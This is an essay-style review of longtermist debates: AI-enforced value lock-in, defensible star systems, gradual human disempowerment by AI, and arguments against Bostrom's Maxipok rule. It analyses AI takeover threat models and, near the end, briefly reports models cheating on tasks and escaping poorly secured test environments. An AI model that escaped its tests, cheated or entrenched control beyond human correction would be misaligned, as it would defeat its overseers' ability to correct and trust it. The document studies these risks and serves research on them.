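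The founders of such a regime would first teach an AI their constitution. A written constitution doesn't settle questions that its writers never considered, but the AI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the founders and remember their answers. They would then store copies of the AI in many places. If each copy had a 1 per cent chance of random damage between checks, most of the copies in a set of three would be damaged only 0.03 per cent of the time, and in a set of five about 0.001 per cent.

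Working AIs might still change their values as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each hard question, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Other AIs would serve as police and soldiers, so the regime would not depend on human troops, who could join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd.

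Finnveden and colleagues consider it more likely than not that a society could remain stable in this way for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They argue only that this is feasible. It is also unclear how much mortality contributed to the instability of past regimes. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the succession of leaders was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

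The scheme would fail if nobody could align an AI with the constitution. Misaligned AIs might then rule instead, possibly for just as long. The scheme could also fail if the AI's values changed as it learned. A new idea might change them if they are spread across many habits of thought, as ours seem to be. The regime could ban dangerous lines of thought or even halt all progress, but a society that stopped developing technology too soon would be stuck on Earth when the Sun made it uninhabitable.

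Philosophical reflection might also defeat the scheme. If careful thinkers always end up with much the same values, constitutions that permit free inquiry will eventually lead to the same outcome, and only regimes that suppress inquiry would preserve their differences. Rivals are a more practical obstacle. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military power supports the institution, and even then a stronger alien civilisation could overthrow it.

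A regime need not start with the whole apparatus. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", he imagines a world government that can secure itself for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. This works only if the regime becomes safer with each period, as in Thorstad's model. If each period is twice as long as the one before and carries a 10 per cent chance of collapse, the regime has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the chance of collapse starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

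### Star systems that nobody can seize

Lasting differences might also arise without a world government. Suppose that several groups settle space, and that any of them can defend a star system even against a much richer attacker. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to expect defenders to have this advantage. The distances are enormous, it is hard to hit a target from light years away, and defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever claimed a system first could then keep it indefinitely.

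The rules for sharing out the stars would therefore have lasting effects. Most of the universe would go to the most powerful groups at the time if settlers could keep whatever they found, or to the richest groups if governments auctioned the stars. Settlement could begin soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

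Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found a way past them, and a new weapon could end the defenders' advantage in space too. MacAskill answers that weapons stop improving once a civilisation has discovered every possible technology. The outcome then depends on whether defence is still easier than attack at that point, which nobody can know now.

Secure borders also don't stop the people inside them from changing their values. A group might hold the same thousand galaxies for a billion years while its values drifted as much as Europe's have since the Middle Ages. Territory preserves values only when combined with something else, such as AI enforcement, rulers who never die, or the ability to design children and digital minds who share their makers' beliefs. MacAskill expects all of these to become possible and thinks people in power will want to use them. He guesses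 that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly in ways other than extinction or AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. Neither estimate comes from a model, and both assume that AGI will probably arrive within our lifetimes.

### Gradual disempowerment

A lasting change could also come about without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improves slowly and no AI ever tries to seize power. They make six claims:

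1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly provide what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, people will have less influence over them.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
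5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If enough of these systems go wrong together, humans will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and perhaps not even to keep themselves alive.

Most people get their money from work, and their spending influences what the economy produces. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, that influence. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would be slower than its competitors, so even managers who disliked handing decisions to AI would have to do so or go out of business.

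Culture has depended on people because ideas could spread only through human minds. A belief that destroyed the communities holding it therefore tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AIs wrote, passed on and acted on could survive whatever it did to humans. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. People published their conversations with it, these became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

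Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives even dictators a reason to keep them reasonably healthy and content. States funded by oil already depend less on their people and tend to answer to them less. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI for its police and administration could become far less dependent on its people and less accountable to them. Elections might continue while AIs drafted and interpreted the laws and advised the politicians who voted on them.

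Each system may not be able to correct the others. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem from the economy to politics without solving it.

### Why no single event has to kill anyone

In gradual disempowerment, people lose control through the individually reasonable decisions of companies, officials and consumers, whereas in a takeover AIs seize power at a particular moment. No AI need intend any harm. The result might be a rich society in which people live comfortably but decide nothing. Alternatively, AI businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can no longer afford food. Humans could then die out through rising prices and failing supply chains, without an attack.

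Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand over the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He puts most of that probability on a handover between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying by 2050. This is his personal estimate, and it is much more specific than anything Kulveit and colleagues claim.

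The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a similar distinction in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2024). A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms from AI, which weaken economies and political institutions until a shock that a healthier society could have withstood causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment, unlike her accumulative scenario, needs no triggering event or collapse, since the economy might keep growing long after humans had lost control of it.

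Without a decisive event, it is harder to say when the loss becomes permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a useful test, under which humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI isn't enough, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. By this test, the citizens of a country run entirely by AIs are not disempowered if they could still replace the AIs, though they may not find out whether they could until they try.

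### Could AI representatives protect people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the main critique, argues that the most convincing versions of the disempowerment scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding all the power. People would lose their wages, but some would still own shares, land and data centres. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to these owners. If AIs did earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Human owners would still decide what culture to pay for, and could hire AIs to invest their money and defend their interests.

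The critic finds it especially hard to see how the people at the top would lose power. Presidents and the heads of AI companies could ask an honest superintelligence whether they were about to lose control. They would be few enough to reach an agreement, and AI could help them reach it. At worst, they could wait in bunkers while their AI representatives competed, and later take charge of whatever the representatives had won.

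Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates among the possible remedies, so the two sides disagree mainly about how far people could rely on them. A loyal delegate can defend only what its owner has, so it would do little for someone with no property in a country whose government had stopped listening to voters. Even property may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

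The critic also gives a stronger version of the story, in which honest delegates are available but unpopular. About twenty companies compete to sell advanced AI. Users prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and they come to think it fair for AIs to spend some resources on their own goals. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy. The critic finds this more convincing than expected, but still guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

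This disagreement is smaller than it seems on the question of what lasts. A world in which a few hundred people own everything and never die would also be a lasting trajectory change, and the critic agrees that economic forces could produce it without a coup.

### Warnings, backlash and the first measurements

The critic also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to study it as it develops and to use powerful AI to help solve it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a related objection, that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress, since people who were losing their jobs would have strong reason to resist and could still vote and strike.

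This depends on the warning coming early enough. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple economic model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only shortly before it is complete. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), another theoretical model, unemployment can rise gradually and then jump, because it becomes cheaper for a whole industry to replace its human firms than to keep cutting their staff. People might therefore have little reason to protest until they had lost most of their bargaining power. Both results follow from assumptions about production, so they show only that a late warning is possible.

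Direct evidence so far concerns individuals. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of doctors who used AI for twelve weeks to look for growths in the bowel. Their detection rate was 21 per cent lower when the AI was taken away. The paper's own model assumes that people need existing skill and practice to learn, and that they forget what they don't use. Under these assumptions, human skill collapses and doesn't recover once AI capability passes a threshold. But people can lose a skill without losing power. Most of us can't grow our own food, but we still have some influence over farming.

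*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) comes closer to measuring power. It compares what a person could have achieved without an AI adviser with what they can expect to achieve while they keep using one, judging both by the person's original goals. In the model, the adviser's influence can grow until the person is less able to get what they want through their own choices, even though their goals haven't changed. The model leaves out advisers that change a person's goals, another possibility that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

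*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots and suggests how it might spread to society. People would first compete with teams of humans and AIs rather than AIs alone. If those teams worked faster and won even though their work no longer reflected human values, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values. The paper presents this as a possible route to the more permanent and structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. None of this research has yet tested whether a government that needs its citizens less also becomes impossible for them to reform, and the disempowerment would be permanent only if it did.

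### What a thorough sceptic should do

Someone could reject all these mechanisms and hold that nothing short of the end of civilisation has a lasting effect. Maxipok doesn't fit this view, because it also aims to prevent permanent tyranny, which such a sceptic doesn't believe is possible. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, the rule that fits is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives.

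Under this rule, guarding against a pandemic or nuclear war that could end civilisation would still make sense. But there would be no long-run reason to work on AI alignment, because a self-sustaining machine civilisation would count as a survivor. The rule might even favour an early handover to AI, if machines were harder to wipe out than people.

Most people who prioritise preventing extinction don't want to conclude that a misaligned AI's bad goals would fade over time. They therefore have to explain why those goals would last when human values wouldn't. The natural explanation is that machines can copy their goals exactly, check them against stored originals and pursue them without ageing. But people could use the same machines to preserve a constitution, good or bad, so anyone who gives this explanation accepts that human values could be locked in too.

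## The case against maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe, 2025 to 2026

If extinction isn't the only event with lasting effects, people who want to help the distant future have to choose between making that future more likely to happen and making it better. Users of the EA Forum debated that choice for a week in March 2025. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, asked them how strongly they agreed that "reducing the chance of our extinction" was a better use of effort "on the margin" than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" meant considering where the next talented person or funder would do the most good. "Our" meant all Earth-originating intelligent life, not just humans.

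*Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) collects comments from the voters, who did not all use the same definition of extinction. If an AI killed every human and went on to live well, that wouldn't count as extinction, but Tremlett did want to count it if the AI felt nothing. Greenblatt couldn't tell which side of the question covered his priority, preventing AI takeover. He thought a takeover would be worse for the long-run future than the end of all life on Earth, because aliens might use whatever we leave. William Kiely wrote that he had ignored the definition. Because the voters were answering different questions, their reasons are more useful than the tally.

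Effective altruists usually compare problems by scale, tractability (how much difference extra effort would make) and neglectedness (how little effort others are making). Many who favoured preventing extinction did so because they thought it more tractable. One voter, Buck, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much harder. Nick Laing asked for an example of future-focused work from twenty years ago that still mattered. Tremlett himself was uneasy about shaping the future at all, because visions he would not have objected to a century ago would probably seem bad to him today.

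Derek Shiller replied in effect that few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future, so a thoughtful person might influence decisions that last. Another user pointed out that nearly every political movement is trying to improve humanity's future. Shiller answered that those movements assume the world will keep working much as it has for the past fifty years, and that far fewer people are planning for a time when AGI is commonplace. Ozzie Gooen worried instead that much of this work is a contest over shares, since if utilitarians capture 5 per cent more of the universe, everyone else has 5 per cent less.

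### Allies and neglect

A participant in the written discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) observed that far more people will support preventing extinction than will support longtermist plans for improving the future. This makes work to prevent extinction easier, but also makes it more likely that someone else will do it.

MacAskill thought the second effect was larger. The US government values small reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them by 0.1 percentage points. He didn't expect anyone to spend this much, but took it as a sign that people would find a lot of money once the danger was obvious. Almost nobody cares as much about putting distant galaxies to their best use. Tremlett and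 another participant doubted the calculation, because officials use the $10 million figure to choose between modest safety measures and it may mean little when applied to a whole country. It also measures what people would pay if they could act together, which is often difficult.

MacAskill argued that nobody can be confident a problem is intractable when hardly anyone has tried to solve it. A decade earlier, he had been very sceptical about work on AI takeover, and there were almost no organisations to fund or join. Research and new organisations then made the field tractable. This is a good reason to spend something on finding out whether work to improve the far future is tractable. It is weaker evidence that such work will prove tractable, because people remember the neglected fields that succeeded, and because researchers can test a vaccine or a safety technique but not a reform meant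 to last a billion years.

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, asked whether the case for improving the future depended on some lasting arrangement being fixed soon. MacAskill thought such a lock-in was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. MacAskill put the chance of Earth-originating intelligence passing a point of no return this century at roughly 1 to 5 per cent. A year later, he guessed under 1 per cent for a similar outcome. Mogensen thought the main danger of this kind was an engineered pandemic, because he doubted that another technological species would evolve after us.

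Support for improving the future may also be broader than it looks. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, saw no benefit in creating happy people for their own sake, but he wanted the people who will exist to have good lives. On his view, preventing extinction saves billions of people, whereas a better future could help an astronomically larger number. MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will be born, so improving the future doesn't benefit particular people either. St Jules replied that one can prefer that a happier person exist instead of a different, less happy one, without thinking it better for either to exist than for neither. Several voters reached a similar conclusion more simply, because they weren't convinced that a future containing factory farms, or digital minds treated like farm animals, would be good.

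Others rejected the choice between preventing extinction and improving the long-run future. Owen Cotton-Barratt expected most AI catastrophes to leave an intelligence that could settle space, so he classed nearly all work on AI risk as improving the future. Another forum user, jackva, thought the debate might do harm, because few projects fall predictably into one category and discussing in public how much extinction risk to accept in return for other benefits could drive away potential allies.

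### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill made the distinction differently in a series of essays that August. In *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), "surviving" means avoiding futures worth roughly nothing, whether because humans die out or because a misaligned AI takes over. "Flourishing" means making the future better given that we survive. Preventing AI takeover, which had been hard to classify during the debate week, therefore counts as work on survival.

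Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is approximately S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. MacAskill believes that F is low. According to Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, even if we survive, we'll probably get only a small fraction of the value we could have had.

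Suppose, for example, that the chance of survival, S, is 80 per cent and the value of the future if we survive, F, is 20 on a scale where the best possible future scores 100. The expected value is then 16. Making survival certain would raise it to 20, while making every surviving future perfect would raise it to 80, a gain sixteen times as large. But nobody can make either perfect, and raising S or F by a tenth of its present value would increase the expected value by the same amount, from 16 to 17.6. The sixteenfold difference shows how much more room there is to improve F, but not how quickly effort would improve it. MacAskill accepts that flourishing is probably less tractable than survival, and claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

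The low estimate of F depends on a view about value that MacAskill set out in Tremlett's symposium. If value is proportional to resources, twice as many galaxies, used equally well, are twice as good. A civilisation could then lose most of the possible value by reaching only a few of the galaxies within its reach, or by using them inefficiently. If only a tiny proportion of the ways of using a galaxy come close to the best one, a society could survive and prosper but still miss almost all of the possible value.

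### Splitting the value of an action

*Against Maxipok* (2026), Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, is the short version of *Beyond Existential Risk*, in which MacAskill and Guive Assadi use a similar model to argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule for choosing priorities. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone wastes the time or money they could have used. The gain in expected value from doing x is

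ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does x, and Pb is the probability in the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if one does x and no catastrophe happens, and Kb is the corresponding value in the baseline.

If a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the future is Px × Kx with the action and Pb × Kb without it. Subtracting the second from the first, then adding and subtracting Px × Kb, gives the formula's two terms. MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

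Neither term covers actions that make a catastrophe less bad, because every catastrophe counts as zero. MacAskill had mentioned one such action in the symposium: making a misaligned AI's future somewhat better even if the AI killed us all. Anyone worried about vast suffering would want a third term for such work.

In a hypothetical case called Strong World Government, reducing the risk of extinction also makes the future less valuable. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

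If the future without a world government is worth 1, then Pb is 0.99, Kb is 1, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95.

| Part of the calculation | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 1 | +0.01 |
| Trajectory impact | 1 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Overall impact | 0.01 − 0.05 | −0.04 |

A 5 per cent loss isn't drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe, so Bostrom's rule excludes it and supports the world government, contrary to the result of the calculation.

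With these values, the world government would be worthwhile only if the risk it removed were greater than 5 per cent. This result depends on the case covering a single century. If terrorists posed the same 1 per cent risk in every later century, the total would reach nearly 6 per cent after six centuries, and a government that removed all of it would be the better choice. MacAskill and Assadi can answer that they need only one realistic case in which the rule gives the wrong result. But deciding whether a real case is like theirs requires estimating how long the danger would last and judging whether lasting authoritarian control is 0.5, 5 or 50 per cent bad.

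### The premise that futures come in two kinds

To test the rule, MacAskill and Assadi first restate it more exactly as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-run future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its existential impact. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90 per cent of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88 per cent. If this is true, few actions greatly improve the future without also greatly reducing the risk of catastrophe.

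Dichotomy is the premise that would support Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe. It holds that nearly all futures are worth either very little or nearly as much as possible. In MacAskill and Assadi's exact version, nothing we do can produce an outcome outside those two clusters. As they grant, the differences within each cluster must also be small compared with the gap between them. If both conditions hold, and we can change the chance of catastrophe at all, trajectory impact hardly matters and Bostrom's rule follows.

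They find Dichotomy implausible at first sight, because a permanent dictatorship could be worth almost anything, but they examine three arguments for it.

### Convergence

MacAskill and Assadi use gravity to illustrate Bostrom's idea that good civilisations converge. An object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or crashes, while one that stays farther away escapes. Similarly, perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value will go on to achieve 90 per cent.

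A dictator might discover what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear that they would change his mind. A society without a dictator could also fail to work out what is good, or be unable to act on what it had learned because of earlier decisions. Competition might push every society towards the same form, but people who understood the process could agree to stop it.

A better argument for convergence is that people soon run out of things to buy for themselves. Suppose someone's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of y adds the same amount. If the next unit of x is worth 1,000/x and the next unit of y is always worth 1, the person will keep the first 1,000 units and give away the rest. Someone with 2,000 units gives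 away half, and someone with a million gives away 99.9 per cent. People who own galaxies would therefore spend almost everything on doing good, even if they cared about it only a little.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no limit. A person may want to live for as long as possible, or to collect star systems as others collect stamps. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, their combined demand has no limit. People might also pursue mistaken moral aims, such as filling the galaxies with temples to their god.

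A reader of the paper defended convergence against this last point, arguing that people who want to do what is right but aren't sure what that is should come to agree as they share evidence. This doesn't work for people with fixed moral aims, since someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows may agree on all the facts and still differ. Even people who do come to agree may be wrong about what is good. The argument would still support something like Dichotomy, because trajectory work can change little if all futures resemble one another. But it requires most of the people who control the future to be humble and morally motivated, and MacAskill and Assadi recommend promoting such people.

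### A ceiling on value

Perhaps there is a limit to how good the universe can be, and most surviving civilisations will come close to it. In one version, total value rises with the sum of everyone's welfare, but ever more slowly, towards a maximum.

Common sense offers some support. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, with no war, little suffering and a restored natural world. A society across all the accessible stars might be unimaginably larger, yet few people would give up the certainty of the smaller one for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill said he was reluctant to accept even a 10 per cent chance of a similar society twenty times as large, with a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who values a society in proportion to its size should accept,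 because the gamble is worth twice as much on average. MacAskill called the subject a mess, since views on which extra happiness counts for less also have serious problems.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives three reasons why a ceiling doesn't rescue Dichotomy. One is that the ceiling has to be at a convenient height, low enough that most surviving civilisations get near it, but high enough that we aren't near it already, or there would be little to gain from surviving.

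Another reason depends on how much welfare exists elsewhere in the universe. Suppose that value equals T/(T + 100), where T is the total welfare in the universe and the ceiling is 1. In an otherwise empty universe, the first 100 units of welfare add 0.5 and the next 100 add only 0.17, so a modest civilisation achieves half of what is possible. If aliens already supply a million units, our first 100 units and our next 100 add almost exactly the same value, because the curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch. In a crowded universe, people who believe in a ceiling should therefore act much like people who don't, and a small flourishing civilisation no longer comes close to achieving all the good it could.

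The most damaging reason is that badness, unlike goodness, seems to have no upper limit. A solar system full of beings in agony would be very bad, and ten such systems would plausibly be ten times as bad. There are about 10²² accessible star systems. If one flourishing system is near the ceiling of goodness, a universe devoted entirely to suffering would be over 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that universe were greater than about one in 10²², and the theory would support extinction rather than Bostrom's rule.

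One reader thought that enormous numbers of miserable lives were very unlikely if people could end their own lives, unless someone created suffering as a threat. But farm animals can't choose to die, and digital workers might not be able to either. Even if such an outcome is very unlikely, the argument requires a probability of only one in 10²². Anyone who wants to keep a limit on how good the future can be must also accept a limit on how bad it can be, which MacAskill and Assadi find very implausible.

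### If the best is far better than the rest

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. For someone who cares only about pleasure, it would be whatever produces the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is thousands of times better than anything else a civilisation is likely to make, a future that isn't full of it is worth little compared with one that is.

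They make the claim precise by setting a threshold. From all the uses of resources that are likely if humanity survives, they exclude the harmful ones and any that are at least 90 per cent as efficient as the top thousandth. The claim is true if the rest are worth on average less than a thousandth as much as the very best uses, meaning those at least 90 per cent as efficient as the most efficient.

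The case depends on how the best uses of matter compare with the uses that future people are likely to choose. Showing that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless isn't enough, because people can make rare arrangements on purpose, as General Motors does when it makes cars.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of happiness his epilepsy brought. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceptions of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than their physical causes, and there are signs that pleasure does too. Both could be true. Holding twins may be less than twice as good as holding one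 newborn, while holding any newborn is many times better than eating ice cream.

A thought experiment gives some evidence against the claim. Suppose you can choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best possible experience, followed by nearly ten years that feel neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so if you would choose the ten years, you presumably don't think the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as your own best. But you may not be able to imagine the best possible experience, and there was no evolutionary pressure to make people as happy as a mind could be. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but nothing could improve them as much that quickly. This may be why intense pain is easier to cause than intense joy, though a designed mind might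 have joys as intense as our worst pains.

MacAskill and Assadi conclude that nobody should be confident either way, and think that other theories of value make the question even harder. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is unclear how anyone could tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than watching a sunset.

### A divided universe

Even if valorium is thousands of times better than anything else, different groups may control different parts of space, and only some may want to make it. If those groups hold 31 per cent of the resources instead of 30, the future achieves about 31 per cent of the possible value instead of 30. The same applies to convergence, when only some societies are heading towards the best outcome. A small change in who holds power when settlement begins could therefore make a small but lasting difference, even if it prevents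 no catastrophe.

A reader replied that division into enough groups might support Dichotomy instead. The future's total value would depend heavily on which group is larger if there were only two, but with a vast number of groups, the good and bad ones would tend to average out. Every future in which humanity survives would then have about the same total value, so what matters most would be surviving until the division.

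The mathematics supports this if the groups' values are independent. The typical variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, so the average of a million groups would vary a thousandth as much as a single group. But the groups would all come from the same planet, and they might share an AI system's constitution, a law about digital minds or a moral movement that began before anyone left. Anything that affected all of them would change the average however many there were. The reply is therefore a good reason not to try to improve one group among a million, but it doesn't apply to work done before the groups separate on what they will share.

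### Uncertainty about the premise

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we don't know whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose futures fall into two clusters on one theory and are spread evenly on another. Anyone who takes both theories seriously should assign some probability to futures between the clusters, so the combined forecast isn't dichotomous.

MacAskill and Assadi notice a gap in this argument. Dichotomy could still dominate the decision if much more is at stake when it is true. Whether more is at stake depends on how one compares value across moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do so and whether it is possible. MacAskill and Assadi find little reason to think that the best futures would be better if the arguments for Dichotomy from convergence or from a ceiling on value were right. For the argument from valorium, some methods of comparison do imply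 that the best futures would be better.

They think those methods prove too much. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary ones, a 1 per cent chance to its being a hundred thousand times better, and a 0.1 per cent chance to its being ten billion times better. Multiplying each chance by its ratio gives 100, 1,000 and ten million, so the least likely view outweighs the others, and an even more extreme one would outweigh that. A method that always favours the most extreme theory isn't a good basis for choosing Bostrom's rule.

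Uncertainty weakens the case for trajectory work too. If there is a one in ten chance that futures vary continuously, and trajectory work is useless otherwise, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if continuous variation were certain. Someone fairly confident of Dichotomy can therefore reasonably give most of their effort to preventing catastrophe, but not adopt a rule of giving all of it.

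### A rule of thumb or a principle

One critic in the online discussion objected that the paper treats Bostrom's rule as a claim that could be true or false. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb, and one judges a rule of thumb by how often it gives good advice compared with the alternatives. On this view, MacAskill and Assadi refuted a much stronger principle, which the critic wasn't sure Bostrom or most of his followers had ever accepted. The critic roughly accepted Dichotomy but had also argued against the strong principle, on the grounds that other rules of thumb might work better.

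MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that their version is "precisified", and they say that in their experience people commonly defend the rule by appealing to something like Dichotomy. Bostrom also seems to mean it as more than a rough guide when he says that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's first four priorities. But Strong World Government shows only that the rule can fail, and a rule that failed in one important decision in a hundred might still be the best one available.

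The same critic proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most lasting arrangements that predictably move us away from the best outcomes may leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would have been without them. If so, they are existential catastrophes, and people who follow Bostrom's rule are already trying to prevent them. The critic allowed for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. This version is harder to refute than the original because a few counterexamples don't affect it. Under this version, the two sides disagree only about smaller losses, like the 5 per cent in Strong World Government.

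The critic's other complaint was that people can't abandon a rule until they have something better to follow. MacAskill and Assadi do suggest projects, which they call "grand challenges". Some would delay permanent decisions, for example by requiring governments to renew major treaties or by temporarily banning claims on space resources. Others would improve the decisions themselves, by spreading power over AI among several countries and companies or by encouraging people to reflect on their values beforehand. But the paper doesn't compare the expected results of these projects with those of work on pandemics or AI takeover. MacAskill comes closest to an answer in the symposium, where he argues that neglected fields often turn out to be tractable, but this supports exploring such projects more than it supports any one of them.

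A reader of Forethought's summary thought Bostrom's rule gives too little guidance, because nobody knows whether slowing AI development or continuing it would reduce the risk more. This is a fair point, but anyone applying a rule that also considers the quality of the future would have to answer the same question and several others.

Another reader argued that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values should last, or even on how to decide. A group that set out to improve the future anyway might have to impose its plan on the rest. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals partly avoid this problem, because rivals can agree to postpone a decision without agreeing on what it should be. For example, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space wouldn't commit anyone to a particular use of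 them, though whichever country expected to get there first would give up the most.

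## What risk estimates and public warnings should measure, 2023 to 2026

Many longtermists seemed to be changing what they worked on while philosophers argued about Bostrom's rule. In May 2026, Hutchinson wrote that people who cared about the next trillion years had mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone a decade earlier, but now worried more about dangers that would probably leave people alive, such as a few humans using AI to seize extreme power. She had found little writing that explained the change apart from one paper by MacAskill, so she asked people for their reasons.

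### Why longtermists talk less about extinction

One reason, Hutchinson writes, is that alignment looks more promising. Ten years ago, it seemed possible that AI would never understand human goals. Today's models can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request, and when they go wrong the motive is often easy to recognise, as when they cheat to finish a task. She wrote this before the reports of AI models escaping their tests. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, models broke out of poorly secured test environments and reached outside systems. A model that understands its instructions can still exceed them, so the progress she describes removes only part of the reason to fear a takeover.

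The speed of progress also affects whether a few people could seize control of AI. At a moderate speed, they can see the advantage coming and plan to take it before governments respond. If AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent in a few days, nobody would have time to do this, and if the change were very slow, governments could adapt. Hutchinson adds that the US federal government opposes AI safety laws more strongly, and respects the separation of powers less, than she might have expected at such a time.

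Other influences could have changed people's minds without giving them good evidence. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made AI leaders' pursuit of power more vivid. Political division in the United States made protecting democracy seem more urgent. Concentrated power is also believable to more of the public than extinction is, so anyone building a coalition has an incentive to emphasise it. Hutchinson worried that she was partly deferring to the mood around her.

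But she also doubted her old view, for two reasons. Her sense that reforms fade comes from a world without superintelligence, and preventing extinction this decade does little for the distant future if humanity dies out a few decades later. She decided to give risks that would not cause extinction somewhat more priority than before.

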